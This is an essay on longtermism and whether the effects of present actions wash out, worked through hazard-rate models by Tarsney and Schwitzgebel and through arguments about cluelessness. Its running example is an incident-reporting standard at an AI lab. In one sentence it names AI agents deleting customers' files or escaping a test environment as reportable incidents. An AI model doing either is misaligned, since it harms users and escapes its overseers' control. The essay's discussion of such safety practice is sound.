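# Do the Indirect Effects of Present Actions Wash Out Before the Long-Run Future?

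## The question and the terms it needs

Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, roughly define longtermism as the view that making the distant future go better is one of the main moral priorities of the present. A natural doubt is that people alive today can do very little about the distant future, because later events will undo what they did, supersede it, or make its effects indistinguishable from random variation. Philosophers call this washing out. Some writers answer that advanced AI could fix values or power in place, so that influences at work at that moment would last. The dispute matters to anyone who works on AI safety indirectly, by writing standards, training researchers or changing habits inside companies, because much of the good or harm they do depends on other people's later choices.

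### An incident-reporting standard

In a hypothetical case, a researcher writes a standard for reporting incidents at AI companies, and one AI laboratory adopts it. The standard requires staff to record any event of a certain kind, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files or getting out of its test environment, pass the record to a named manager within a day, and keep it for later study.

The direct effect is on how the laboratory handles incidents. Managers hear of faults sooner, engineers repair them, and fewer users suffer the same fault twice. The indirect effects come through changes in background conditions. Staff come to think of reporting as normal and keep the habit when they change employer. A rival copies the document to reassure its customers. A civil servant borrows its definitions for a draft regulation. Some indirect effects may be bad. For example, managers who can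 point to a standard may feel safe enough to release a model early.

Whether an effect is direct or indirect depends on how the action causes it, not on its size or how long it takes. A repair that prevents an accident ten years from now is still a direct effect of the standard, while a change in office gossip next week that makes engineers at another firm a little more careful is an indirect one.

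### Where the idea of diffuse contributions comes from

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) gave AI researchers terms for describing this kind of contribution. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) They took these terms from system-safety engineering, which studies how complex operations such as chemical plants and aircraft stay safe, and particularly from the work of Nancy Leveson, Charles Perrow and Richard Cook.

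Older methods of accident analysis start from a failure and reason backwards along a chain of events to a "root cause". Hendrycks and Mazeika object that a chain captures only linear causality, leaving out feedback loops, multiple causes acting together, and remote conditions that made the failure likely without triggering it. On the view they adopt, safety is a property of the whole system of people, machines and rules, and investigators should ask how various factors contributed to an accident. It follows that reviewers are wrong to demand a direct link from each piece of safety research to a particular failure.

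To put this into practice, they wrote the "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. One question covers the hazards or failures that the work reduces directly, and another covers its "diffuse effects", meaning the contributing factors it improves. Their unordered list of close to thirty such factors sorts fairly naturally into four groups.

| Kind of factor | Entries on the list | How the reporting standard might bear on it |
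|---|---|---|
| Design | Redundancy, defence in depth (several layers of protection), transparency, least privilege (no more permissions than a task needs), loose coupling, separation of duties, fail-safes, interlocks, monitoring tools, the cost of safety features | Reports show engineers which safeguards fail |
| Checks and records | Inspection and maintenance, test requirements, safety constraints, standards, certification, audits, incident reports, documentation, operating procedures | The standard belongs in this group, and so do the reports that follow from it |
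| People | Safety culture (the attitudes of a system's makers towards safety), safety team resources, whistleblowers, less room for human error | Staff learn that a report does not bring punishment |
| Pressures | Incentive structures, productivity pressure, competition pressure, social pressure, rules and regulations | Customers begin to expect reports from rival laboratories too |

Hendrycks and Mazeika would count even the improved reporting inside the laboratory as diffuse, because it removes no specific failure. Drawing the line at the action's immediate target is more useful for the running example. The laboratory's own reporting is then a direct effect, and everything that spreads from it is indirect.

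A weakness of the sheet is that researchers name the factors their work affects but aren't asked how large the effect is. In a sample sheet for a paper on anomaly detection (training a model to notice unusual inputs), Hendrycks and Mazeika list incident reports, audits and the study of near-misses. These entries are plausible, but a reader couldn't tell from them whether the contribution was worth a week's work or a career. Two other questions on the sheet are relevant to how long a contribution might last: whether future human-level AI would make the work obsolete, and whether the method would survive competitive pressure.

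They also argue that early work has lasting effects. They cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, according to which about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. They also point to the early Internet protocols, whose designers left out security, a gap that still harms users. They quote Milton Friedman's remark that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around", and a reporting standard could be such an idea. This evidence makes a good case that the standard could still matter in 2050, but it covers only years and decades, so it doesn't show whether the standard would matter in the year 3000.

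By 2026 the organisational side of this was a common view among AI safety researchers. In the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give system safety its own section. They write that when a company discovers worrying behaviour in one of its models, the danger depends largely on what the company does next, and its staff may escalate the problem or play it down. They trace system safety to work on aircraft flight control and nuclear reactors, and note that audits of organisational safety are still uncommon in AI. Their short list of research directions that apply to every area of risk, from cyberattacks to child protection, includes organisational safety and shared incident reporting.

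The contributors add that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, and they want research into why companies fail to apply safeguards they already have. That is close to a direct endorsement of the researcher's project, but it rests only on agreement, since they were ranking research problems and had no measurements of how many accidents a reporting standard prevents.

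### Expected value, sign and time

The value of the standard is the counterfactual difference, which is the difference in value between a world with the standard and one without it. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) likewise measure the benefit of an option as an increase in value over a status quo, for instance one in which somebody wastes the money.

Nobody knows in advance how either world will turn out, so the comparison has to use expected value. This is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. Suppose the standard costs the laboratory £40,000 in staff time and has a 10 per cent chance of preventing an accident that would do £1 million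 of damage. The expected saving is £100,000, so the net expected value is £60,000. If the chance is only 3 per cent, the expected saving falls to £30,000 and the net expected value to minus £10,000. The sign of an action is whether its net expected value is positive or negative, and it can depend on a probability that nobody has measured.

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something undoes an effect or makes it irrelevant. If each year brings a 5 per cent chance that the laboratory drops the standard or that new technology makes it pointless, the effect lasts about twenty years on average. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the same arithmetic to civilisation. If the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, cutting it to a tenth makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. Real hazard rates need not be constant, and formal models of decay differ mainly in what they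 assume about how the rate behaves over time.

The long-run future means the period starting roughly a thousand years from now, though authors put the boundary in different places. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that the "far future" starts a hundred years after the decision, so an effect that ends after three centuries would reach their far future but not the long-run future as defined here.

### Cessation, unpredictability and redundancy

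Someone who says the standard "won't matter in the long run" could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The effect may cease. The laboratory might go bankrupt in 2031, its staff might move to different firms with other habits, and no regulator might ever open the document. After some years, everything anyone cares about would then be as it would have been if the researcher had not done the work.

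Or the effect may continue in a way that nobody could have predicted. Because of the standard, the laboratory hires one engineer and passes over another. The engineer it hires moves to a new city and has children with someone she would not otherwise have met, and a thousand years later a good part of the population exists only because of the standard. Greaves and MacAskill make the same point in the 2019 version of their paper with the decision about when to cross a road, which can also change who is later born. They therefore distinguish two versions of the washing-out claim. The ex post version concerns an action's actual effects, and they think it certainly false. The ex ante version concerns the effects an agent can expect given what she knows when she acts. It can be true even if no effect ever fades, and it is the version that matters for decisions.

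An unpredictable effect can still have a nonzero expected value. The engineer's unforeseen descendants can be left out of the calculation only if the possible good and the possible harm balance, and whether they do is disputed.

The remaining possibility is that the effect was redundant. Suppose another group would have published an equivalent standard two years later, and the same laboratory would have adopted it. Then the researcher only made the reporting start two years earlier, however many centuries the practice lasts. Hendrycks and Mazeika make this point when they warn that a researcher's expected marginal impact is lower on a crowded problem. If a historian in the year 2500 found every AI company still filing reports in the researcher's format, she would have disproved cessation, but she couldn't tell whether the effect was redundant without knowing what the other group would have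 done.

All of them can shrink the expected difference between acting and not acting, so writers easily confuse them, but they call for different responses. A researcher who fears cessation might try to get the standard written into law. If the problem is redundancy, that effort would be wasted, and the researcher would do better to pick a subject that nobody else is working on.

### The washing-out worry

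Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the thesis that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. The 2019 version of the argument includes a simple piece of algebra. Let *t* be the length of the short run and *T* the whole span under consideration. Let ΔS be the average difference in expected value per unit of time that one action makes, compared with another, during the short run, and ΔL the average difference afterwards. The total difference is then

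*t* · ΔS + (*T* − *t*) · ΔL.

Because *T* − *t* is so much larger than *t*, even a tiny ΔL can decide the sign of the total. If the short run is a hundred years and civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, which comes to ten million years in expectation, then ΔL outweighs ΔS once it is more than a hundred-thousandth as large. If the reporting standard did 100 units of good a year for a century, an average harm of slightly more than a thousandth of a unit a year after that would make the total negative.

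The washing-out hypothesis is that ΔL is even smaller than that. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill described the worry that the expected differences between actions may decay so fast that near-future effects contribute most of the expected value. In 2019 they had called this the most serious objection to their view. They accept that the hypothesis holds for trivial choices, such as whether to click one's fingers, but deny that it holds for a society deciding how to spend its money.

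Their reply relies on persistent states, which are conditions that tend to last once the world is in them. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley compare the world to a golf ball that gusts of wind push around a putting green. The ball's position at any moment is little help in predicting its later position, until it drops into a hole and stays there. Human extinction is a persistent state, so an action that changes its probability has effects that do not fade.

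This reply establishes less about the reporting standard than it may seem to, because Greaves and MacAskill need only one option whose expected effects last to refute the hypothesis for a society with money to spend. They offer spending aimed at a particular danger, such as asteroid detection or research on AI safety, and deliberately leave aside the long-run knock-on effects of ordinary good works such as handing out malaria nets. Strong longtermism, as they define it, could therefore be true even if the indirect effects of nearly everything else wash out. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney write that the standard arguments support a minimal longtermism but not the expansive kind, on which far-future effects settle the value of people's options in all or nearly all choices. They reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible, and the researcher's standard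 falls between the two.

The researcher also cannot ignore the indirect effects of writing a standard merely because they are indirect. Greaves and MacAskill argue that for someone who simply wants to do the most good, an indirect benefit counts the same as a direct one. They contrast this with medicine, where a doctor who favoured socially useful patients would damage patients' trust in doctors. Nothing comparable is at stake in the researcher's decision, so she may ignore the standard's remote consequences only if they have shrunk to nothing in expectation.

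If the remote consequences have shrunk to nothing, her problem is manageable. She needs to know whether staff at the laboratory report more faults than before, whether engineers repair them, what the paperwork costs, and whether managers release models sooner because of the standard. Comparing laboratories that adopted the standard with those that didn't would largely answer these questions within a few years. If the remote consequences have not shrunk to nothing, a difference of a thousandth of a unit a year is enough to overturn the result of that comparison, and no study of laboratories could detect a difference that small.

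## How the effects of an action die out

No one can measure whether an action's remote consequences shrink to nothing, so philosophers model the decay instead. Their answer depends mostly on the hazard rate they assume.

### A fifty-fifty chance every century

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that nothing people can do today has more than a negligible expected benefit a billion or more years from now. He also argues that nobody can tell which actions would help so distant a future, but in arguing that the benefit is negligible, he grants that people can guess correctly.

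Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a fund for long-term causes, hoping it will lead to a trillion extra happy people living more than a billion years from now. A long series of events must connect the gift to those lives. Each event must happen because of the gift and be necessary for the final result, so if any of them fails, the gift makes no difference to that result. Later events may counteract the gift's effect, so that humanity escapes extinction for a year but not for a billion years. They may also make the gift redundant, because humanity would have been around in a billion years anyway.

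Schwitzgebel then supposes that the chain has a 50 per cent chance of breaking in each century. The chance that it is still intact is a half after one century, a quarter after two and 1 in 1,024 after ten. After a billion years, or ten million centuries, it is roughly 1 in 10^3,000,000. Even if the gift could lead to 10^50 happy lives, the highest cap he considers, the expected benefit would be practically zero.

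Larger possible benefits matter much only if their probabilities don't shrink faster than the benefits grow. If a donor has one chance in a trillion of producing a trillion lives, one in ten trillion of producing ten trillion, and so on, each possibility adds one expected life, and the total keeps rising for as long as larger populations are possible. But if the donor has one chance in ten quadrillion of producing a trillion lives, and the probability falls by a factor of twenty for each tenfold increase in lives, the total never exceeds 0.0002 lives, however many people could exist. Schwitzgebel thinks the second set of numbers is closer to the truth. One voter among ten million has roughly a one in ten million chance of casting the deciding vote. The first set would make a donor's chance of adding a trillion lives after a billion years only a hundred thousand times smaller. Schwitzgebel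 finds that hard to believe, since at least 999 billion other people, with plans of their own, would have to live in between.

The 50 per cent figure is only illustrative, and Schwitzgebel also tries more favourable numbers. He supposes that if humanity survives the next 10,000 years, it has a 1 per cent chance of nearly eliminating existential risk and locking in good values. After that, he assumes only a 1 per cent chance per million years that something undoes the donor's work. The chance of lasting a billion years is then 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent, and multiplying by the initial 1 per cent gives roughly four in ten million. He regards this as hopeless too, since the donor must still multiply by the chance of mattering at all during the first 10,000 years. But four in ten million is vastly larger than one in 10^3,000,000, and nearly all of the difference comes from the lower hazard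 rate.

A tiny expected benefit is still more than nothing, but Schwitzgebel adds that thinking about the remote future takes effort and introduces errors into decisions that people could otherwise make on better evidence. If the expected gain is a quadrillionth of a life, he writes, it may not be worth a millisecond of thought.

His argument is about the future beyond a billion years, and he is much less dismissive of effects over the next thousand. He allows that some people or organisations today might do things whose consequences stay good or bad on balance for that long, and he leaves open whether the cut-off comes after ten thousand years or ten million. Even at his 50 per cent rate, about a thousandth of the original chance remains in the year 3000. Whether that is too small to matter depends on how much is at stake.

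### How low the hazard rate would have to be

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (*Synthese*, 2023), Tarsney calculates how low the hazard rate would have to be for spending on the far future to beat a good way of helping people now. He does not commit to a value for the rate itself.

Tarsney's benchmark for helping people now is $1 million spent on public health in poor countries. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, so $1 million saves about 333 lives. Tarsney counts each life saved as 30 quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs (one QALY is a year of life in full health), which makes the benchmark 10,000 QALYs.

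The alternative is to spend the $1 million on reducing existential risk, for instance through research on engineered pandemics. This spending aims to put the world into a *target state*, which in this example is one where an intelligent civilisation exists in the part of the universe reachable from Earth. Tarsney measures time from a point a thousand years from now, and *p* is the amount by which the grant raises the probability that the world is in the target state at that point.

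He deliberately sets *p* low. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on its own survival for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. That effort would take about 10^16 working hours. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total, so *p* is two trillionths of one percentage point, which is 2 × 10^-14, or one in 50 trillion.

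Exogenous nullifying events can later cancel whatever the grant achieved. A negative event takes the world out of the target state, as a self-destructive war would. A positive event brings the world into the target state regardless of the grant, for example if a new intelligent species evolves on Earth after humans have died out. In both cases, the state of the world no longer depends on the grant. "Exogenous" means only that the donor's choice doesn't change the probability of the event, so people may well cause it.

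If nullifying events come at a constant rate of *r* per year, the probability that none has happened by year *t* is e^(-*rt*). At 1 per cent a year this is 37 per cent after a century and about one in 22,000 after a millennium. Write *v*(*t*) for how much better it is, per year, for the world to be in the target state than out of it, and *T* for the time when the universe or the Solar System can no longer support life. The expected value of the grant is then

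EV = *p* × ∫ *v*(*t*) e^(-*rt*) d*t*, taken from 0 to *T*.

In the steady-state version, people never leave the Solar System. Civilisation produces 6 billion QALYs a year, about what Tarsney thinks it produces today, and lasts at most 500 million years. Multiplying 6 billion by *p* gives 0.00012 QALYs, so the grant adds, in expectation, about one hour of healthy life for every year that its effect lasts. The effect would have to last about 83 million years on average to match the benchmark, which corresponds to a break-even *r* of 1.2 × 10^-8, or slightly more than one nullifying event per hundred million years. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding. The chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may alone exceed it.

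In the cubic-growth version, people start settling other stars when the clock starts and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and so, roughly, does the number of stars, each of which supports 300 million people on average. The value at stake becomes

*v*(*t*) = *v*ₑ + *v*ₛ × *n*(*t*),

where *v*ₑ is the yearly value on Earth, *v*ₛ the yearly value per settled star, and *n*(*t*) the number of settled stars. Exponential decay eventually overtakes any cubic growth, so the total stays finite, but a lower *r* delays that moment. The integral of *t*³e^(-*rt*) over all future time is 6/*r*⁴, which means that dividing *r* by ten can multiply the value of the grant by ten thousand. The break-even rate in this version is about 0.000135, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years.

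The table gives the value of the grant as a multiple of the benchmark, so that anything above 1 favours reducing existential risk.

| Rate *r* per year | Average wait for a nullifying event | Steady state | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10^-4 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 10^-6 | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 10^-8 | 100 million years | 1.19 | 450 billion |

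These figures depend on guesses that Tarsney deliberately made unfavourable to longtermism, and the break-even rates change greatly when he relaxes them. He cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which implies a *p* of at least 10^-7, five million times his own. If *p* is only 10^-10 and the Solar System one day holds a hundred times as much value as now, the steady-state break-even rate rises to 0.006, or about one nullifying event every 170 years.

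Tarsney is fairly confident that *r* is below 1 per cent a year. The most pessimistic academic estimate he knows of is Martin Rees's, which gives humanity a 50 per cent chance of surviving the century, or a risk of about 0.7 per cent a year. He sees no clear reason to rule out a value as low as 10^-20, and he declines to pick a best guess.

He also keeps *r* constant, although many people think that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be safer later. Thornley points out in his *Summary* of the paper that this view is compatible with a constant rate, because the constant rate applies only after the first thousand years, and the dangerous period could be over by then.

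Starting so late makes the model easier to defend, but it also hides much of what a sceptic would dispute. In a 2022 critique of a working version, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry complain that the benefit has to persist for a thousand years before Tarsney begins to model persistence. The model puts everything that could go wrong in that time into *p*. This is tolerable for extinction, because surviving the next ten years is plainly a precondition for surviving the next thousand, as even the sceptic in their imaginary dialogue concedes. It would be a serious omission for the researcher's incident-reporting standard. If the laboratory has a 5 per cent chance each year of abandoning the standard, the chance that it still uses the standard after a thousand years is about 5 in 10^23.

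### Averaging over hazard rates

Putting a best estimate of *r* into the formula can give an answer that is wrong by a factor of thousands.

Suppose she is 99 per cent confident that *r* is 1 per cent a year, and gives the remaining 1 per cent of her credence to a rate of 10^-8. (Schwitzgebel's two scenarios are close to these, since a 50 per cent chance per century is about 0.7 per cent a year, and 1 per cent per million years is 10^-8 a year.) With a constant rate, an effect lasts 1/*r* years on average if nothing else cuts it short. Her expected duration is

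0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 100,000,000 = 99 + 1,000,000 years,

or about a million years. Her best estimate of *r* would have given her 100 years. Averaging the two rates first and then taking the reciprocal is no better, and gives 101.

The unlikely rate contributes almost all of the expected duration because a duration can be very long but can't be shorter than zero. The high rate adds only a century, and if it is wrong, the effect will last a million times longer on average. She can consistently assign the effect an expected duration of a million years and still expect it to vanish within a lifetime or two. There is an even chance that it is gone within about 70 years, and only a 1 per cent chance that it reaches the year 3000.

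The same thing happens if she follows the effect through time. At the start she puts the chance of a nullifying event at about 1 per cent a year. If the effect lasts a thousand years, she has strong evidence that the rate was always low, because an effect facing the high rate would almost certainly have disappeared. Her credence in the low rate has risen from 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent. She now puts the chance of a nullifying event in the following year at less than one in 20,000, although the actual rate has not changed. As Tarsney explains, uncertainty about a constant rate acts like a discount rate that falls over time towards the lowest rate the person considers possible.

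This is why some defenders of longtermism complain that its academic critics, Schwitzgebel and David Thorstad among them, neglect *model uncertainty*, uncertainty about which model is right and what numbers belong in it. The complaint has some force against Schwitzgebel's argument, in a 2022 blog post, that humanity cannot survive a million years with an existential risk of 1 in 100 per century. At that rate, the chance of survival is indeed about 2 in 10^44. But a reader who gives a 10 per cent chance to the risk falling to one in a million per century should put humanity's chance of lasting the million years at almost 10 per cent. Richard Yetter Chappell replied the next day in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), calling this and three other objections interesting but ultimately unpersuasive.

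The complaint is less fair to the later paper, where Schwitzgebel does consider a low hazard rate and gives it the same 1 per cent credence as in the example above. But he doesn't use it to calculate an expected total for the whole future. He counts only what happens after the first billion years, whereas at a rate of 10^-8 most of an effect's expected duration falls within roughly the first hundred million years.

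Averaging doesn't guarantee that longtermism wins, either, because a long duration is decisive only when there is a great deal of value to preserve. In the steady-state version, with Tarsney's cautious numbers, the person with 1 per cent credence in the low rate should value the grant at about 0.012 times the benchmark. No distribution of credence over *r* could take it above 6 times the benchmark, which is its value if nullifying events never happen. In the cubic version, the same 1 per cent credence makes the grant worth more than four billion times the benchmark.

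Tarsney asks what minimum credence a reasonable person must give to the favourable possibilities, which avoids inventing a full probability distribution for every unknown. If there is at least a one in a thousand chance that people settle the stars, and at least a one in a thousand chance that *r* is 10^-6 or lower if they do, the grant is worth at least 47 times the benchmark. Adding a one in a million chance of a far denser civilisation, in which computers using a star's whole energy output run 10^25 happy minds per star, raises the figure to more than a hundred billion.

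Friedman and colleagues think that this exercise favours longtermism by assuming too much about the expected value of space settlement. Tarsney does need to assume that settlement is not bad on average in the cases where it falls short of the densest scenario. Someone who fears that a civilisation spread over many stars would contain more misery than happiness has no reason to accept this assumption.

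### Resting a decision on small probabilities

The grant now looks excellent, but almost all of its value comes from extremely unlikely outcomes. Philosophers call such cases Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a slim chance of an infinite reward is a reason to believe in God. Being willing to let a tiny probability of an enormous payoff decide what to do is called *fanaticism*. Friedman and colleagues think that Tarsney's framework commits him to fanaticism, and that he has not justified being fanatical.

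Tarsney shares some of the worry. To gauge how Pascalian a choice is, he suggests removing an equal amount of probability from the best and worst outcomes of each option, and seeing how much must be removed before a different option comes out ahead. Removing 10^-18 or less might be enough to make public health the better choice on sceptical assumptions about settlement, hazard rates and the value of a single grant, while on optimistic assumptions it might take 10^-8 or more. He concludes that there are reasonable grounds to worry that the case for longtermism depends on taking expected value to fanatical extremes.

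There is no agreed rule for when a probability is small enough to ignore. Tarsney has proposed one in which the answer depends partly on how uncertain the agent is about everything her choice doesn't affect. He suspects that this rule still requires her to prioritise existential risk when doing so has the higher expected value, but he calls the case borderline and says that other reasonable estimates could reverse this conclusion.

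The calculation includes both a small *p* and a low credence in a low hazard rate, and the second is more troubling. The value of *p* is tiny largely because $1 million is a tiny share of what humanity could spend. Many grants together would have a much larger effect, just as a million voters can decide an election that none of them could decide alone. But more grants would not make a low hazard rate more likely. If nullifying events are common, they cancel the effects of everybody's grants. A person who is comfortable with voting could therefore accept a small *p* and still refuse to base her decisions on a one in a million chance of a very stable future.

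### Attractor states

Greaves and MacAskill's persistent states, also called attractor states, are more likely than most conditions to have a low hazard rate. But in Tarsney's model, an action makes a lasting difference only if the state it brings about persists and the state that would otherwise have come about would have persisted too. He calls these requirements persistence and complement persistence.

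In the simplest case, the hazard rate is *r* = *a* + *b*, where *a* is the yearly chance that the world leaves the state the action brought about, and *b* is the yearly chance that it would have entered that state anyway. If the laboratory has a 5 per cent chance each year of dropping the reporting standard, and without the researcher's work would have had a 50 per cent chance each year of adopting an equivalent one, then *r* is 0.55 and the difference she made lasts less than two years on average. Even if the laboratory never dropped the standard, the difference would last only two years on average.

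For extinction, *b*'s counterpart, the chance of coming back, is unusually low. A bankrupt company can find new investors and a later parliament can restore a repealed law, but an extinct species has no members left to reverse the outcome. Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that replacements for human civilisation, whether from Earth or elsewhere, arise at a rate of no more than one per million years. Human extinction would also persist without anyone acting to maintain it. Schwitzgebel accepts a version of the point. He says that if people could obliterate the Earth today, it would be reasonable to think that doing so would make the billion-year future much worse.

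Survival, however, might not be an attractor state. If the risk of extinction stays at 1 per cent a year, a civilisation that escapes one catastrophe lasts only another century on average, after which the effect of the escape has washed out. Preventing extinction has a lasting effect only to the extent that the survivors may become much safer. This need not be likely to matter, as the averaging example shows, but anyone who gives it no credence should expect even preventing extinction to have a short-lived effect.

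Tarsney expects changes to institutions or social values to have a higher *r* than the prevention of extinction, because later generations can undo them fairly easily, or achieve them later if the present generation fails. This is an intuition, and he doesn't put numbers on it. It fits Thorstad's argument in *The scope of longtermism* that longtermism may hold for fewer decisions than its supporters suppose. In a talk on that paper, Thorstad grants that it probably holds for a philanthropist who is free to give to any cause, but says that it holds much less often for other decisions.

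An effect can also last without mattering. For example, someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be reasonably confident that it will still be there in a million years and wouldn't have been otherwise. Tarsney sees a more serious version of this problem in the survival of civilisation, which might last for millions of years but swing between good and bad institutions so that its average value is close to zero and saving it achieves little. He doubts this, since the good and bad periods would have to cancel almost exactly, but thinks the possibility deserves investigation.

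An effect can last without any attractor state if what it changes follows a random walk. Suppose the quality of a society's moral values moves up or down one step at random in each period, with equal chances and nothing pulling it back. A push from step 2 to step 3 then raises its expected position by one step at every later time, even though the society will soon be at neither step. If safety culture drifted like this, a small improvement now would never fade in expectation. But if something such as competition between companies keeps pulling it back to a usual level, the improvement fades at a rate that depends on the pull. Tarsney mentions random walks but leaves them out of his model.

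Averaging over hazard rates therefore helps the case for the reporting standard less than it helps the case for preventing extinction. The researcher would need some credence that the laboratory would keep the standard for millions of years and that no laboratory would otherwise have written anything like it. It is hard to think of a reason to give that even one chance in a million. The standard could more plausibly affect the far future without lasting. If an incident report in 2029 leads engineers to fix a fault that would have contributed to human extinction, the standard will have had its effect by 2030, even if the laboratory then abandons it. Its contribution to the far future is then a small addition to *p*, and the relevant hazard rate is that of human survival.

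An action can also do long-run harm in the same way. Tarsney notes that *p* is a difference between two probabilities and can be negative. If the standard leads managers to release a dangerous model early, it may lower humanity's chance of survival, and a reduction of one in 50 trillion would reverse the sign of every value in the table.

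## How effects become impossible to predict

Tarsney and Schwitzgebel both ask how soon an action stops making a difference. Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, starts from the opposite worry, that most actions go on making a difference more or less forever and nobody can tell whether it is for the better.

### Small acts and later generations

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves gives the example of someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Like the laboratory's choice of engineer, helping her changes who is later born. It delays other people by a few seconds, which is almost certainly enough to change which sperm fertilises an egg that day. Everything the resulting child does is then an effect of helping the old lady.

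Lenman uses this as an argument against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, a handout for an ethics course, breaks the argument into steps. Many important acts change who will later exist, and a great many trivial acts help to cause such acts. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. If rightness depends on actual consequences, people can hardly ever know whether they are acting rightly. The Holocaust changed who was born in later generations on an enormous scale, so a consequentialist would have to say that it is nearly impossible to know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. Since he plainly did act wrongly, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

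A consequentialist can answer that people should judge acts by their expected consequences, which depend on what the agent knows. According to the handout, a human life also doesn't become less valuable because other lives are at stake, so ignorance about remote effects is no reason to care less about near ones. Giving up consequentialism wouldn't remove the problem because, as Greaves says, any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

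### Effects that cancel only in expectation

If helping the old lady across the road changes who exists, the remote effects don't shrink to nothing, because the difference between one child's whole life and another's is already larger than the good of helping her. Greaves therefore rejects the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's comparison of remote effects to ripples on a pond, which die out as they spread.

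The mathematics of random walks counts against the other idea, that the remote effects are so numerous that the good and bad ones must roughly cancel. Suppose an act has a million remote effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. Many cancel, but the total is still about 800 units from zero on average, because its typical size grows with the square root of the number of effects. If the act has a foreseeable benefit of ten units, it has only about a 50.4 per cent chance of turning out better overall than doing nothing, and more remote effects would bring that chance closer to 50 per cent.

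The ten units remain in the expected value, however, because such a walk averages zero over all the ways it could go. Greaves defends this average by appealing to symmetry. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. Someone with no reason to favour either story should find them equally probable, so their contributions to the difference in expected value cancel exactly. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it harmless. The agent needs to estimate only the expected difference between the possible futures, not how good each would be as a whole, which would be hopeless.

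Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the Principle of Indifference, which tells people to give equal credence to possibilities when they have no more evidence for one than for another. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. If a book's colour is unknown, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" seems to give red a probability of a half, but dividing them into ten colours gives it a tenth. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false and admits that she can't state the right restriction, but she thinks that rejecting every version would lose too much. The statistics of medical trials, for example, commonly start from a "flat" prior, which is an indifference assumption, and patients sensibly act on the results. She finds it obvious that the principle, whatever its exact form, applies to the dictator stories. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*,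 a later discussion note, disputes her distinction between simple and other cases and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

Even if Greaves is right, her reply covers only effects that the agent has no reason to connect with one option more than the other. She counts an effect as foreseeable if the choice shifts its probability in a definite direction, even if the effect remains unlikely. On her view, the researcher considering the incident-reporting standard can ignore the engineer's unforeseen descendants, but not the chance that managers release a model early because of the standard, since there is a specific reason to expect this and a different reason to expect safer releases. Greaves calls this kind of conflict complex cluelessness.

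### Dolphins and nuclear war

Schwitzgebel thinks that people are clueless even about preventing human extinction, the action longtermists are most confident in. He grants that the usual case for prevention is tempting, but says it is easy to build equally good cases for the opposite, and gives two.

The first case, about dolphins, starts from one explanation for the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, which is that technological species soon destroy themselves. Suppose humans are almost certain to destroy themselves within 10,000 years, and to wreck the planet for other animals in the process. Let a year with humans and other thriving species be worth *X*, a year with the other species alone *X*/100, and a year on the ruined planet *X*/200. Over a billion years, carrying on until the catastrophe yields about 5 million *X*, nearly all of it after humans are gone. If people instead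 stopped having children now and died out peacefully, the total would be 10 million *X*, so on these assumptions humanity would do best to die out now.

In the second story, a nuclear war would make humanity more likely to survive the next 10,000 years. The war would have a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity, but would otherwise frighten the survivors into reducing existential risk from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent a century for the whole period. Humanity's chance of surviving would be 13.3 per cent without the war (0.98^100) and 14.0 per cent with it (0.95 × 0.981^100).

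Schwitzgebel endorses neither conclusion. He wants the reader to suspend judgement, so he sets arguments of equal weight against each other, a method he takes from the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. He recognises that rough equality wouldn't be enough. If preventing extinction had a 50.1 per cent chance of being good for the distant future and a 49.9 per cent chance of being bad, a longtermist could multiply the small difference by trillions of lives. He therefore suggests that the good and bad possibilities should balance exactly, or that people should treat the expected billion-year effect as equal to the short- or medium-term effect unless they have strong grounds not to. Failing that, he would say that expected-value reasoning misleads more than it helps in such cases.

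The stories depend too heavily on their assumptions to show an exact balance. In the dolphin story, a future in which humans and other species thrive for the whole billion years would be worth 1,000 million *X*, so a probability of slightly more than half a per cent is enough to make staying the better option. Schwitzgebel replies that if humans left, a more peaceful intelligent species might evolve, perhaps from dolphins or bonobos, and last longer than humans would. The comparison then depends on two probabilities that nobody has a good way to estimate.

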